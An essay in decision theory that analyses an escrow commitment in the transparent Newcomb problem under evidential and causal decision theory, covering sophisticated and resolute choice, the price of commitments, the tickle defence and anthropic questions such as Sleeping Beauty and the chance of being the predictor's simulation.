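Dawn Drescher turns the problem into two stages. At the first stage, the agent knows the rules but hasn't seen the boxes, and she may put $1,001 of her own money in escrow. She gets it back only if she one-boxes. At the second stage, she sees both boxes and chooses. The predictor is perfect, so it foresees whether she will use the escrow as well as what she will do afterwards. Her final payoffs, counting a lost deposit as a loss, are:

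| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow, one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Escrow, two-box | $999,999 | −$1 |
| No escrow, one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| No escrow, two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The escrow changes only the payoffs from two-boxing. Taking Box A as well still brings in $1,000, but it now costs her the $1,001 deposit, so she ends up a dollar worse off whether Box B is full or empty. A deposit of $1,000 would leave her indifferent, and with a smaller one she would still prefer to take both boxes. She can still take both after making the $1,001 deposit, but she has no reason to.

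With a perfect predictor, some of these outcomes can't occur, and EDT doesn't define the value of an act with probability zero. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, avoid this by requiring every act to have nonzero probability in the agent's model of the world. One can do the same here by treating the perfect predictor as the limit of predictors with ever lower error rates. Once the agent has seen Box B, the comparison between one-boxing and two-boxing is the same at any nonzero error rate.

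### Three ways to approach a sequence of choices

Economists and philosophers have long studied people who can foresee that their later choices will spoil their present plans. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, take a standard example from Hammond's *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (1976), in which a man is considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But if he starts, he will be addicted by the time he could stop, and he will then prefer to keep taking it.

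A myopic or naive chooser assumes he can follow any path he likes and sets out on the one that now looks best. He starts taking a drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, predicting what he would choose at each later point before picking his first step, so he never starts taking the drug. A resolute chooser settles on the best plan at the outset and carries it out even if he would by then prefer something else, so he starts taking the drug and then stops. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, credits the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice to an article by Strotz. McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice.

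Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. He would like to hear them sing and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. If he is sophisticated, he has his crew tie him to the mast. Steele and Stefánsson assume, like many in the field, that rational agents choose in this way. Hey and Lotito's experiment with 50 students suggests that most people do not. They classed the majority as naive or resolute and very few as sophisticated.

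Unlike the addict and Ulysses, the evidentialist in front of the boxes wants the same thing throughout, which is as much money as possible. She maximises expected utility, yet she makes plans she won't keep. Hey and Lotito point out that someone who obeys expected utility theory doesn't have this problem in risky choices.

This is because each chance event in their decision trees has a fixed probability that doesn't depend on what the person will do later. But in the transparent Newcomb problem, the probability that Box B is full depends on what the agent would do if she saw it full. Before looking, she therefore rates a plan to leave the thousand far above a plan to take it. Once she has looked, the probability is settled, and she would rather take the thousand.

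### Myopic choice

At the first stage, a myopic evidentialist compares complete plans by what she would expect to receive if she followed them. One-boxing is worth M with or without the deposit. Two-boxing is worth K without the deposit and −$1 with it.

The two best plans are tied, so she has no reason to use or avoid the escrow. In practice, tying up money has a small cost, such as a transaction fee or lost interest. If the fee is a dollar, the plan with the escrow is worth $999,999 and the plan without it is still worth M, so she skips the escrow and still intends to one-box.

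When she sees the boxes, she still prefers to take both. The predictor foresaw this and left Box B empty, so she gets $1,000. Her mistake was to value declining the escrow as if she would one-box afterwards, when she could have known that she wouldn't.

### Sophisticated choice

A sophisticated evidentialist starts with the choices she might face at the second stage and works back:

1. Suppose she has made the deposit and sees a full Box B. One-boxing gets her $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets her $999,999, so she one-boxes.
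2. Suppose she has made the deposit and sees an empty Box B. One-boxing gets her nothing and two-boxing loses her a dollar, so she again one-boxes. She goes home with an empty box and her deposit.
3. Suppose she has declined the escrow. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether Box B is full or empty, so she takes both.
4. At the first stage, she therefore knows that she will one-box if she makes the deposit and two-box if she doesn't. The predictor knows this too. Given the deposit, Box B is certain to be full and she gets M. Without it, Box B is certain to be empty and she gets K.

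She makes the deposit because doing so is evidence that she will receive a million dollars, whereas not doing so would be evidence that she will receive a thousand. A one-dollar fee doesn't change her choice.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the advantage of the escrow. After making the deposit, she gets only what is in Box B. After declining, she gets what is in Box B plus the thousand. If E is her evidence before she looks, the advantage of making the deposit is

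[P(full | escrow, E) − P(full | no escrow, E)] × M − K

This is the formula for the advantage of one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem, with the escrow in place of the single box. With a perfect predictor, the bracket is 1 − 0, so the advantage is $999,000. The formulas match because the agent doesn't yet know what is in Box B at the first stage. The escrow lets her settle how many boxes she will take while her choice is still evidence about the contents.

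The backward induction is easy to get wrong, because each later choice has to be solved with the payoffs it will actually have. In the usual problem, an evidentialist takes both boxes because the thousand is free, but after the deposit it costs $1,001. As Dawn Drescher points out, if one starts from the usual EDT verdict on the second stage, "take both boxes", the escrow looks like a terrible idea, since it seems to lead to an empty Box B and the loss of a dollar.

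The result also doesn't depend on which scenes the predictor simulates, as long as it simulates her with the deposit in place. Her deposit makes her a one-boxer who leaves the thousand behind even if Box B is empty. Without it, she is a two-boxer. With a perfect predictor, the one-boxer gets M and the two-boxer gets K under every scheme in Dawn Drescher's list.

### Resolute choice

A resolute evidentialist doesn't need the escrow. Before looking, she sees that leaving the thousand behind if she finds the million is part of a plan worth M, and when she finds the million, she carries it out. If the escrow has a fee, she does better than the sophisticated agent by the amount of the fee. A follower of updateless decision theory would act the same way, though she would still regard the plan as best after looking and so wouldn't have to overrule a new preference.

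The difficulty is explaining why the resolute agent leaves the thousand when the time comes. She can see that taking it would make her $1,000 richer, and she cares only about money. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that it makes sense for someone to choose against her preferences to fulfil a plan. They argue that if she values keeping to her plans, the outcomes should include that value. Two-boxing may then no longer be better by her own standards, in which case she isn't overriding her preferences. They suggest that defenders of resolute choice may have in mind a different problem, in which the agent cannot choose again later.

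In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes this other problem and agrees that someone who can bind herself to one-box before the prediction should do so. But binding, as he uses the word, makes her later self something like an automaton. She takes one box because she is executing a plan, and she doesn't decide anything when she sees the money. Schwarz holds that a rational agent might one-box in this way even though she could never rationally decide to one-box.

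The escrow is less drastic than binding, because an agent who has made the deposit still has a real choice at the second stage. It is also less puzzling than resoluteness, because she has an ordinary reason to leave Box A alone.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows what happens without devices like the escrow. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He pays in the morning, so drinking the toxin in the afternoon can't affect whether you get the money. The rules forbid arranging external incentives, such as giving a friend $10,000 to keep if you don't drink.

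*Dynamic Choice* (Andreou 2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier think someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking should go on to drink. In their view, a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, even when it requires a particular act that doesn't serve them. Other philosophers find drinking the toxin so counterintuitive that they count it against the theory. They would presumably say the same about leaving a thousand dollars in a box for the sake of a million that is already in view. So an evidentialist who wants to get rich by being resolute has to accept a disputed view of rationality. She doesn't need that view to use the escrow, because at each step she makes the choice she prefers at the time.

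### Does the first step count as evidence?

Dawn Drescher was not sure that this backward induction was legitimate. In the examples of sophisticated choice that she had read, either the agent's preferences changed between stages or nothing did. She had found none in which the likely payoffs at the last stage depended on an earlier decision. Counting the bad news about Box B that comes with two-boxing seemed fine to her. But she wondered whether this was still sophisticated choice or already choosing between policies, which would take her some way towards updateless decision theory.

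The agent treats an act as news about Box B only at the first stage, when she hasn't seen inside it. EDT consists of this kind of conditional expectation. At the second stage, she just compares amounts of money, and the deposit makes one-boxing pay more. She would be ignoring part of what she knows if she had to count two-boxing as bad news while looking at the contents of Box B, but the backward induction doesn't require this.

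The rules that Everitt and colleagues give for sequences of choices let us check this more formally. In what they call the action-evidential version of EDT, the value of the next act is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is the next act, e ranges over what the agent might observe after it, and u(e) is any immediate payoff. V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing from there, assuming that at each later point the agent chooses the act that is best at that point. In the first stage of the escrow problem, a is making or declining the deposit, and e is seeing Box B full or empty. The rule conditions the probability on a single act rather than on a policy.

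A policy-evidential agent, by contrast, conditions on her whole future plan as well as on her next act. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that has unpleasant side effects and makes its hosts fond of cats. Neither kind of agent would pet a kitten she met, because petting it would be evidence that she has the parasite. Suppose that beforehand she can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent reasons that she wouldn't pet a kitten if she met one, concludes that she probably isn't infected, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't yet treat how she would act around a kitten as evidence, so she goes to the doctor.

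This is the kind of reasoning from hypothetical acts that worried Dawn Drescher. The escrow works without such reasoning, since a sophisticated agent makes the deposit under both versions. Even the policy-evidential agent can't plan to decline the escrow and then one-box, because both versions allow only plans that she would still want to follow at every later point.

However, the action-evidential agent needs to know how the deposit would affect her later choice. Suppose she has no idea, and thinks Box B is 50% likely to be full whether she makes the deposit or not. Making it is then worth $500,000 and declining is worth $501,000, so she declines. The deposit is good news only because she expects to respond to it. This assumes that she can predict her own later choices, but any sophisticated chooser can do that, as Ulysses did when he predicted how he would respond to the sirens.

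Everitt and colleagues consider a related example for the opaque problem, in which an agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Under both versions of EDT she refuses to look, like the evidentialist in Wells's Viewcomb, another opaque example. In both cases, a first step changes what the agent will later do, and she judges that step partly as evidence about the prediction.

Everitt and colleagues also consider a contract that costs $300,000 to sign and requires the agent to pay $2,000 if she two-boxes. Their evidential agents don't sign it because they face an opaque box and would one-box anyway. In the transparent problem, an evidentialist wouldn't one-box without a commitment, so making one is useful to her.

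### The case against

One complaint is that the sophisticated agent pays for something she shouldn't need. If the escrow costs a dollar, she ends up with $999,999, although she knows that declining it and then one-boxing would have got her the full million. Another post by Schwarz, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, discusses a similar complaint about CDT from the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

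In Ahmed's example, the agent faces an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor expected her to one-box. After choosing, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25. A causalist who takes these choices one at a time may one-box, bet that the prediction was right, and get $125. Yet she knows that, given the same prediction, two-boxing and betting that it was wrong would have got her $175.

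Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present act and should treat her later acts like those of another person. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by staying silent, but neither could bring that about alone. His reply also works for the escrow. At the first stage, the evidentialist can't choose "decline and then one-box", because she can't make her later self one-box.

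But the same reply suggests a more serious objection. If her later choice is like another person's, then a sophisticated chooser should value her first step for what it changes. Tying Ulysses to the mast changes where he ends up. But if the predictor has already filled Box B or left it empty when the agent is offered the escrow, the deposit changes only whether she will take the thousand. If Box B is full, she ends up with M if she makes the deposit and M + K if she declines. If it is empty, she ends up with nothing if she makes the deposit and K if she declines. Declining is better by $1,000 in both cases. A critic can say that the evidentialist is arranging to receive good news about a box she can't affect, not outwitting her later self, and that the second stage only disguises this.

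The critic is right that the escrow moves the disputed step earlier. But this is an objection to EDT, and the question here was what a follower of EDT would do. When she compares making the deposit with declining it, she assigns a different probability to Box B being full for each option, as she does in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Anyone who accepts that EDT leads to one-boxing there should accept that it leads to using the escrow here.

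Some evidentialists don't accept this about the ordinary problem, and their reason, the tickle defence, also applies here. If the agent can feel that she is inclined to make the deposit, and the predictor filled Box B on the basis of that inclination, then making the deposit gives her no new evidence and costs her $1,000. This is probably the best argument that an evidentialist would decline. It works only if the predictor fills Box B before she acts. If the predictor waits to see whether she makes the deposit, the deposit gives her evidence that her inclinations can't.

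## When a commitment works and what it is worth

The value of a commitment depends on when the agent makes it. She might pay into the escrow before the predictor has studied her, after it has filled Box B or left it empty but before she looks, or after she has seen the contents. Assume she is sure she isn't the predictor's simulation (a simulated agent might face the escrow too), and without a commitment she takes both boxes whatever she sees.

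### Three moments for committing

If she makes the deposit before the predictor has studied her, the predictor finds a one-boxer and fills Box B. Since the deposit causes the million to be there, the causalist and the evidentialist both make the deposit, and with a perfect predictor both get M instead of K. Many one-boxers in an undergraduate class Schwarz taught argued from the benefits of committing, and after some discussion they agreed that their argument also applies to transparent boxes.

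Under causal decision theory (CDT), a commitment works only if the agent makes it before the predictor gathers its evidence, which may be long before the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. She can't change that evidence afterwards, so under CDT any later commitment comes too late, even if the predictor waits another forty years to fill the box.

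Once the predictor has gathered its evidence, the two theories disagree about the deposit. The causalist uses the same probability of a full box whether or not she makes the deposit. For her it is a sure loss of $1,000, so she would agree to it only if somebody paid her more than that. The evidentialist uses a different probability for each option and, with a perfect predictor, gains M − K by making the deposit.

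After she has looked, the evidentialist has only one probability to use as well. If she sees the million, it is there whether or not she now ties her hands, and tying them costs her the thousand in Box A. The same goes for an empty box. These are the gains from committing when the predictor is perfect:

| When she commits | Gain under EDT | Gain under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor gathers its evidence | $999,000 | $999,000 |
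| After that, but before she looks | $999,000 | −$1,000 |
| After she looks | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

A causalist may not know whether the predictor has gathered its evidence yet. Let t be her probability that it hasn't. Committing gains her M − K in that case and loses her K otherwise, so her expected gain is tM − K. She should therefore commit if t is greater than one in a thousand.

### The price of a commitment

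The escrow returns the agent's $1,001 if she one-boxes, so the deposit isn't really a price. Suppose instead that a notary charges a nonrefundable fee to bind her to one-boxing. With a perfect predictor, an evidentialist who hasn't looked yet compares M minus the fee with K, so she will pay up to $999,000. If the notary charges $998,000, she ends up with $2,000, twice the $1,000 she expects without the commitment.

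With a fallible predictor, the bound agent sometimes finds an empty box and has to leave the thousand behind anyway. Let a be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Being bound is worth aM. Staying free is worth (1 − a)M + K, because she always takes the thousand and finds the million only when the predictor is wrong about her. The most she would pay is the difference:

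aM − [(1 − a)M + K] = (2a − 1)M − K

| Accuracy | Bound to one-box | Free, so two-boxes | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | $499,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |

The payoffs in the 90% row also appear in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), and those in the 75% row appear in the paper by Cooper and colleagues. Both papers are about the ordinary Newcomb problem, where these payoffs are the values of one-boxing and two-boxing.

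Committing breaks even when (2a − 1)M = K, which gives the same 50.05% accuracy as in the ordinary problem. It can be worthwhile even if the predictor is wrong about most of the people who commit. Suppose the predictor fills Box B for 10% of those who commit and 9% of those who don't. Committing then raises the chance of getting the million by one percentage point, which is worth $10,000, and means giving up $1,000.

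Before the predictor gathers its evidence, a causalist would pay the same sums, provided that these percentages describe how the commitment affects the prediction.

The agent could also commit herself less fully. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) allows for partial binding, which fixes what an agent will do in some situations and leaves her free in the rest. She might bind herself to one-box only if Box B is full, which makes her a conformist. Under the standard rule with a 99% predictor, this is worth $10 more to her than the full commitment, since she can still take the thousand when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. But if the predictor tests only what she would do on seeing an empty box, the partial commitment leaves her $10 worse off than no commitment. In Meacham's own version, the predictor puts nothing in the box for conformists. Unless she knows the predictor's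 rule, she should make the full commitment.

### Paying not to look

The evidentialist can also protect herself by having Box B covered before she sees inside. She then faces the ordinary problem, where she one-boxes without any promise. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes a case much like Wells's Viewcomb, called Optional Newcomb, in which an evidentialist pays $1 to stop the experimenters from revealing the contents of the opaque box. She would pay as much for the cover as for the notary, up to $979,000 with a 99% predictor, because each buys her the difference in expected payoff between one-boxing and two-boxing. The $799,000 that Wells's evidentialist would pay not to look is the same difference for a 90% predictor.

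The cover is worth this much only if the predictor forecasts what she will do with the cover on. Under the standard rule, the predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw a full Box B. She would take both boxes, so it leaves Box B empty, and covering it gains her nothing. She would instead need the notary, or some other way to change what she would do on seeing a million dollars.

Information can hurt an evidentialist even when nobody rewards her for one-boxing. Meacham discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

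If an evidentialist hears that she will win, she prefers the bet that wins $2, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers the bet that loses only $1. Both are the bet on the Red Sox, so she can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causalist ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and can expect to make $7. The evidentialist will therefore commit to the Yankees beforehand if she can. If she can't, she would pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing the announcement.

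### The ostrich

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news, and said that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because followers of functional decision theory also one-box and they aren't managing the news. They don't think Optional Newcomb proves it either. The agent who pays to have a box covered looks like an ostrich, but she pays to stop her later self from making a choice she now expects to regret.

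In their own example, she has no such excuse. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They then show him a coloured light in each of two rounds. The light matches the coin 90% of the time, with red for tails and green for heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later round also shows red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He knows that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

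If John is someone who doesn't pay, the coin landed tails with probability 0.9. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged this red light himself, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the light is bright in one round and dim in the other, so that John never has the same experience twice, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the probability of tails for a payer is about 0.867. An evidentialist who cares enough about torture pays the dollar for this lower probability. But payers see more red lights and are tortured exactly as often as everybody else.

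This is a bad result for EDT. (Isaacs and Levinstein allow that requiring agents to choose only ratifiable acts, those an agent wouldn't wish to change while expecting to perform them, would probably prevent it, but they note that this requirement sometimes rules out every act.) But the evidentialist doesn't necessarily make the same mistake when she pays for a cover or a notary, since people who pay for those get the million dollars much more often than people who don't. Nor is she trying to feel better about the box. She would refuse to pay for a pill that would convince her it was full, because people who take the pill are no more likely to have the million. The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks a theory should be called "ostrich" if it recommends that sort of direct tampering with one's beliefs, and Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't.

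The baseball case gives her an even better reply. The games come out the same way whatever she does, so even by a causalist's standards, a person who would back the Red Sox after hearing the announcement is better off with earplugs. She is also better off by those standards with a cover that goes on before the predictor studies her, because it causes her to one-box and so causes the million to be there. The charge of news management therefore fails in these cases, though an evidentialist has to admit that she is paying to avoid a choice her own theory would otherwise lead her to make.

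The charge still applies if the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. The cover then can't cause anything good, and the evidentialist is relying on the same correlation as when she one-boxes in the ordinary problem.

### What she already knows about herself

Some evidentialists deny that she can rely on it. Suppose that the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the predictor has put a million in Box B, and at no other time. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, she learns nothing more about the box from what she does. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something like this tickle. Whatever the predictor detected in her must influence her choice by way of her beliefs and desires, and she can know what those are. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in terms of probabilities.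 If T is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, then for the escrow it implies

P(full | deposit, T) = P(full | decline, T)

The evidentialist then declines the deposit, as the causalist does. She won't pay for a cover either, because with the cover on she would take both boxes.

Eells said little about how an agent comes to know T, but the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that it matters. In his model, the agent starts out unsure what she will do and becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better. While she is undecided, her choice is still good evidence about the box, so in the ordinary problem she drifts towards one-boxing. The closer she gets to certainty, the weaker that evidence becomes. Once her act shifts the probability of a full box by only K/M, one part in a thousand, one-boxing has lost its advantage and the drift stops, leaving her almost sure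 that she will one-box. If she starts out nearly certain that she will two-box, she ends up two-boxing. So the tickle defence works only for some starting points.

Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions. In Huttegger's version, the evidence fades permanently as the agent deliberates, whatever she is inclined to do, rather than as she becomes certain of her act. She may still lean towards one-boxing early on, but once the shift in probability drops below one part in a thousand, two-boxing becomes and remains better, and she ends up certain that she will two-box. Khan finds that exactly how the evidence fades makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, although the method runs into trouble in problems where each option starts to look worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. The choice about the escrow has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with the deposit in place of one-boxing,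 so Huttegger's deliberator would not make the deposit.

All this assumes that once an agent knows her own inclination, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, and a predictor that runs simulations gives another reason for doubt. It reproduces her whole deliberation, including any second thoughts she has after noticing her inclination. If she notices that she wants to make the deposit and then declines it, the predictor will have foreseen that she declines. Her act therefore still gives her evidence about the prediction when she knows her inclination partway through. It stops doing so only when she knows how her deliberation ends, and evidentialists disagree about whether she should go by what she believes then or by what she believed while the choice was still open.

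### Whether the bound act is rational

An excellent reason to commit oneself to an act may not make the act itself rational. David Gauthier thought it did. In a 1989 article, *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor*, he claimed that in a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes it is rational to choose $1,000,000 over $1,001,000. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes the general argument, which Gauthier also applied to nuclear deterrence. An agent can sometimes maximise her expected utility by intending to do something, such as retaliate, even though doing it would not maximise her expected utility. Forming the intention is then rational, and if the intention is rational, so is carrying it out. Gauthier kept revising his view, and in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he warns that his argument sometimes departs significantly from his earlier papers.

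The last step is doubtful, because it may sometimes be rational to make oneself do something irrational. A different defence, one of several Andreou surveys in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, is that a rational agent can refuse to reopen a question she has settled. That would explain how she leaves the thousand behind, but it's less clear that it helps her if she stops to reconsider while looking at the money.

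An agent who has used the escrow doesn't need Gauthier's inference. It matters to one who has nothing but her resolve.

Meacham objects to a different use of commitments, which is to excuse a decision theory's bad results. He considers a principle, which he finds in work by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it. In the transparent problem, an evidentialist who can bind herself does so before she looks and gets rich. Under the principle, it therefore wouldn't count against EDT that evidentialists who can't bind themselves end up poor. A causalist can't get rich by binding herself if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, so EDT would keep its "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT.

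Meacham rejects the principle. By "binding" he means having extra acts to choose from, as the escrow provides, and extra acts make it a different problem. Defending EDT by saying its followers would have been fine with an escrow is like saying they would have been fine in some other situation. Nor can the theory be excused on the grounds that every theory leads to the same disaster without binding, since the followers of some rules still get the million.

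I think he is right about this, so the escrow shows only how an evidentialist who has the opportunity to use it can get rich. It does not justify EDT's advice to someone who never had that opportunity.

### If she never had the chance

Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that we should all commit in advance to one-boxing in any Newcomb problem we may meet. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and nothing for people who would one-box. Everyone takes both boxes here, so the would-be one-boxers get $1,000 and the would-be two-boxers get $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, the commitment gains a person $999,000 in the original problem and costs her $1,000,000 in this one. She should make it only if she thinks she is at least slightly more likely to meet the original.

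A reader of Schwarz's post thought this was easy to judge, because people often reward those they can trust and vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems. The reader still seems right that vengeful demons are rarer than people who reward trust, but this supports a commitment to being trustworthy more than a commitment about boxes.

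Someone who made no preparations could instead follow a different rule. Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" prescribes whatever the agent would have bound herself to do at the start, whether or not she ever could have. Let a strategy s specify an act for every decision she might face, let w range over the ways the world might be, and let P₀ and U₀ be her initial probabilities and utilities. In its evidential version, she picks the strategy with the highest value of

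Σ P₀(w | s) × U₀(w)

and then performs the act that it gives for her present situation. In front of a full Box B, she one-boxes. She needs no willpower and no earlier promise. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, presents functional decision theory in much the same way, as one "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

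The verdict of cohesive decision theory can depend on what "initial" beliefs means. Meacham mentions an agent whose very first beliefs include what is in the boxes. Because there was never a time before she knew, she would take both boxes even if she could bind herself. If P₀ stands for her actual first beliefs, then under cohesive decision theory she should also take both. Meacham prefers to let P₀ stand for the beliefs she ought to have with no evidence at all, and on that reading she should take only one.

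The rule also has drawbacks in other cases. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, although she will probably drink. Meacham counts this against the rule, and he lists one-boxing in the transparent problem as another counterintuitive result.

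An agent who still follows EDT or CDT when she sees the million can't use either theory to justify leaving the thousand. Switching to a new rule at that point is also a commitment made after looking, and under both theories it costs her $1,000. To justify either choice, she would need some reason to doubt that the predictor has already made its prediction.

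## Working out the probability of being the simulation

If the predictor works by simulating the agent, her simulated copy chooses before the predictor fills Box B or leaves it empty. An agent who can't tell whether she is the copy therefore can't be sure that the prediction has already been made, even while she looks at a million dollars. How likely she is to be the copy depends on what the predictor tests and how she would act. In some cases it also depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's place in the world.

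### Where the idea came from

Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, asked what it would take to predict someone's choice reliably. Suppose you think of a counselor at your old summer camp, count the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, the predictor has to know about the camp. You could have used any other memory instead, so Aaronson called the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about you. He concluded that the predictor must be running a copy of you, and that you can't tell whether you are the copy, even by pinching yourself, because the copy does the same.

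One reader raised the same objection as Leong, that simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that your choice could depend on any part of the brain. He later added that the copy needs to exist only at the moment of choosing.

When Scott Aaronson reused the idea that the chooser might be the simulation in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated person finds on opening the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation once it had its answer. With transparent boxes, the predictor has to decide what the simulated person finds before she chooses, because she can already see whether Box B is full or empty.

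Neal reports in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that he wrote a paper on the same idea some twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. He also credits a blogger called Count Iblis, who arrived at the idea independently in December 2005. Neal argues that measuring a person's brain and simulating it is the only plausible way anyone has suggested to predict difficult choices so accurately. Under functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation is a second conscious being. The predictor can still make mistakes, for example if it runs a perfect simulation but a careless assistant fills the boxes incorrectly.

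Others have since found the argument independently. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, assumes a 50% chance of being the simulation. Neal pointed the student to the earlier versions. One commenter compared the agent to someone who knows from family lore that she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, adds that the simulation is useful to the predictor only if the simulated agent doesn't know what she is, because otherwise she might act differently from the real one.

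The probability of being the simulation isn't always 50%, though that is a natural guess when there is one simulated copy and one real agent. The Sleeping Beauty problem shows why people disagree about what probability to use instead.

### Sleeping Beauty

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they let her sleep until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes and doesn't know what day it is, what probability should she assign to heads?

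"Halfers" answer 1/2, because that was the right probability on Sunday and Beauty has learned nothing since. She already knew that she would wake whichever way the coin landed. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Each answer goes with a general rule. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in the actual world. Häggström (2022) explains in *Another presumptuous philosopher* that a follower of SSA starts with ordinary probabilities for what the world is like and only then treats herself as a random sample from the relevant observers. Beauty therefore starts with 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. She then splits the probability of tails equally between Monday and Tuesday, which gives each day 1/4 and leaves heads at 1/2.

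Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one weights each possible situation by the expected number of observers in it. Tails leads to two wakings and heads to one, so tails gets twice the weight and heads has a probability of 1/3.

SSA and SIA both divide the probability of a world equally among the observers in it who share the same experiences. They differ on whether a world is more probable because it contains more observers, so they give the same results if every possible world contains the same number.

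Neal supports the thirders with a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she can accept a bet that wins her $2 if the coin landed tails and loses her $3 if it landed heads. On Sunday she wants her later self to accept, because she would gain $4 after tails and lose only $3 after heads. But if she wakes and gives heads a probability of 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents on the bet and turns it down. If she gives heads a probability of 1/3, she expects to gain about 33 cents and accepts.

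A halfer can reply that Beauty will decide the same way on both days and should count both bets together. So the right bet doesn't by itself determine the right probability. In a technical report on anthropic decision theory, Armstrong claims that a few principles are enough to decide the different variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified.

Neal also has a version without a drug. A sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants a child by him. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman, and if it lands heads, he has one only with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, you know about the coin, and you haven't seen the guidebook. Your birth was certain if the coin landed tails and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed heads, so you should think tails twice as likely as heads. Your mother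 has the same information and should agree.

This is a good argument, though the sailor's two children are very different people. Neal notes that Beauty's two wakings would also differ a little, perhaps because a fly crawls up the wall on one day and down it on the other. His preferred method uses such details instead of SSA or SIA. A perfect simulation might match reality even in these details, so this part of his argument is harder to apply to the predictor.

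SIA has a well-known problem. Suppose that two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who follows SIA will consider the first a trillion times more likely, and hardly any experiment could change her mind.

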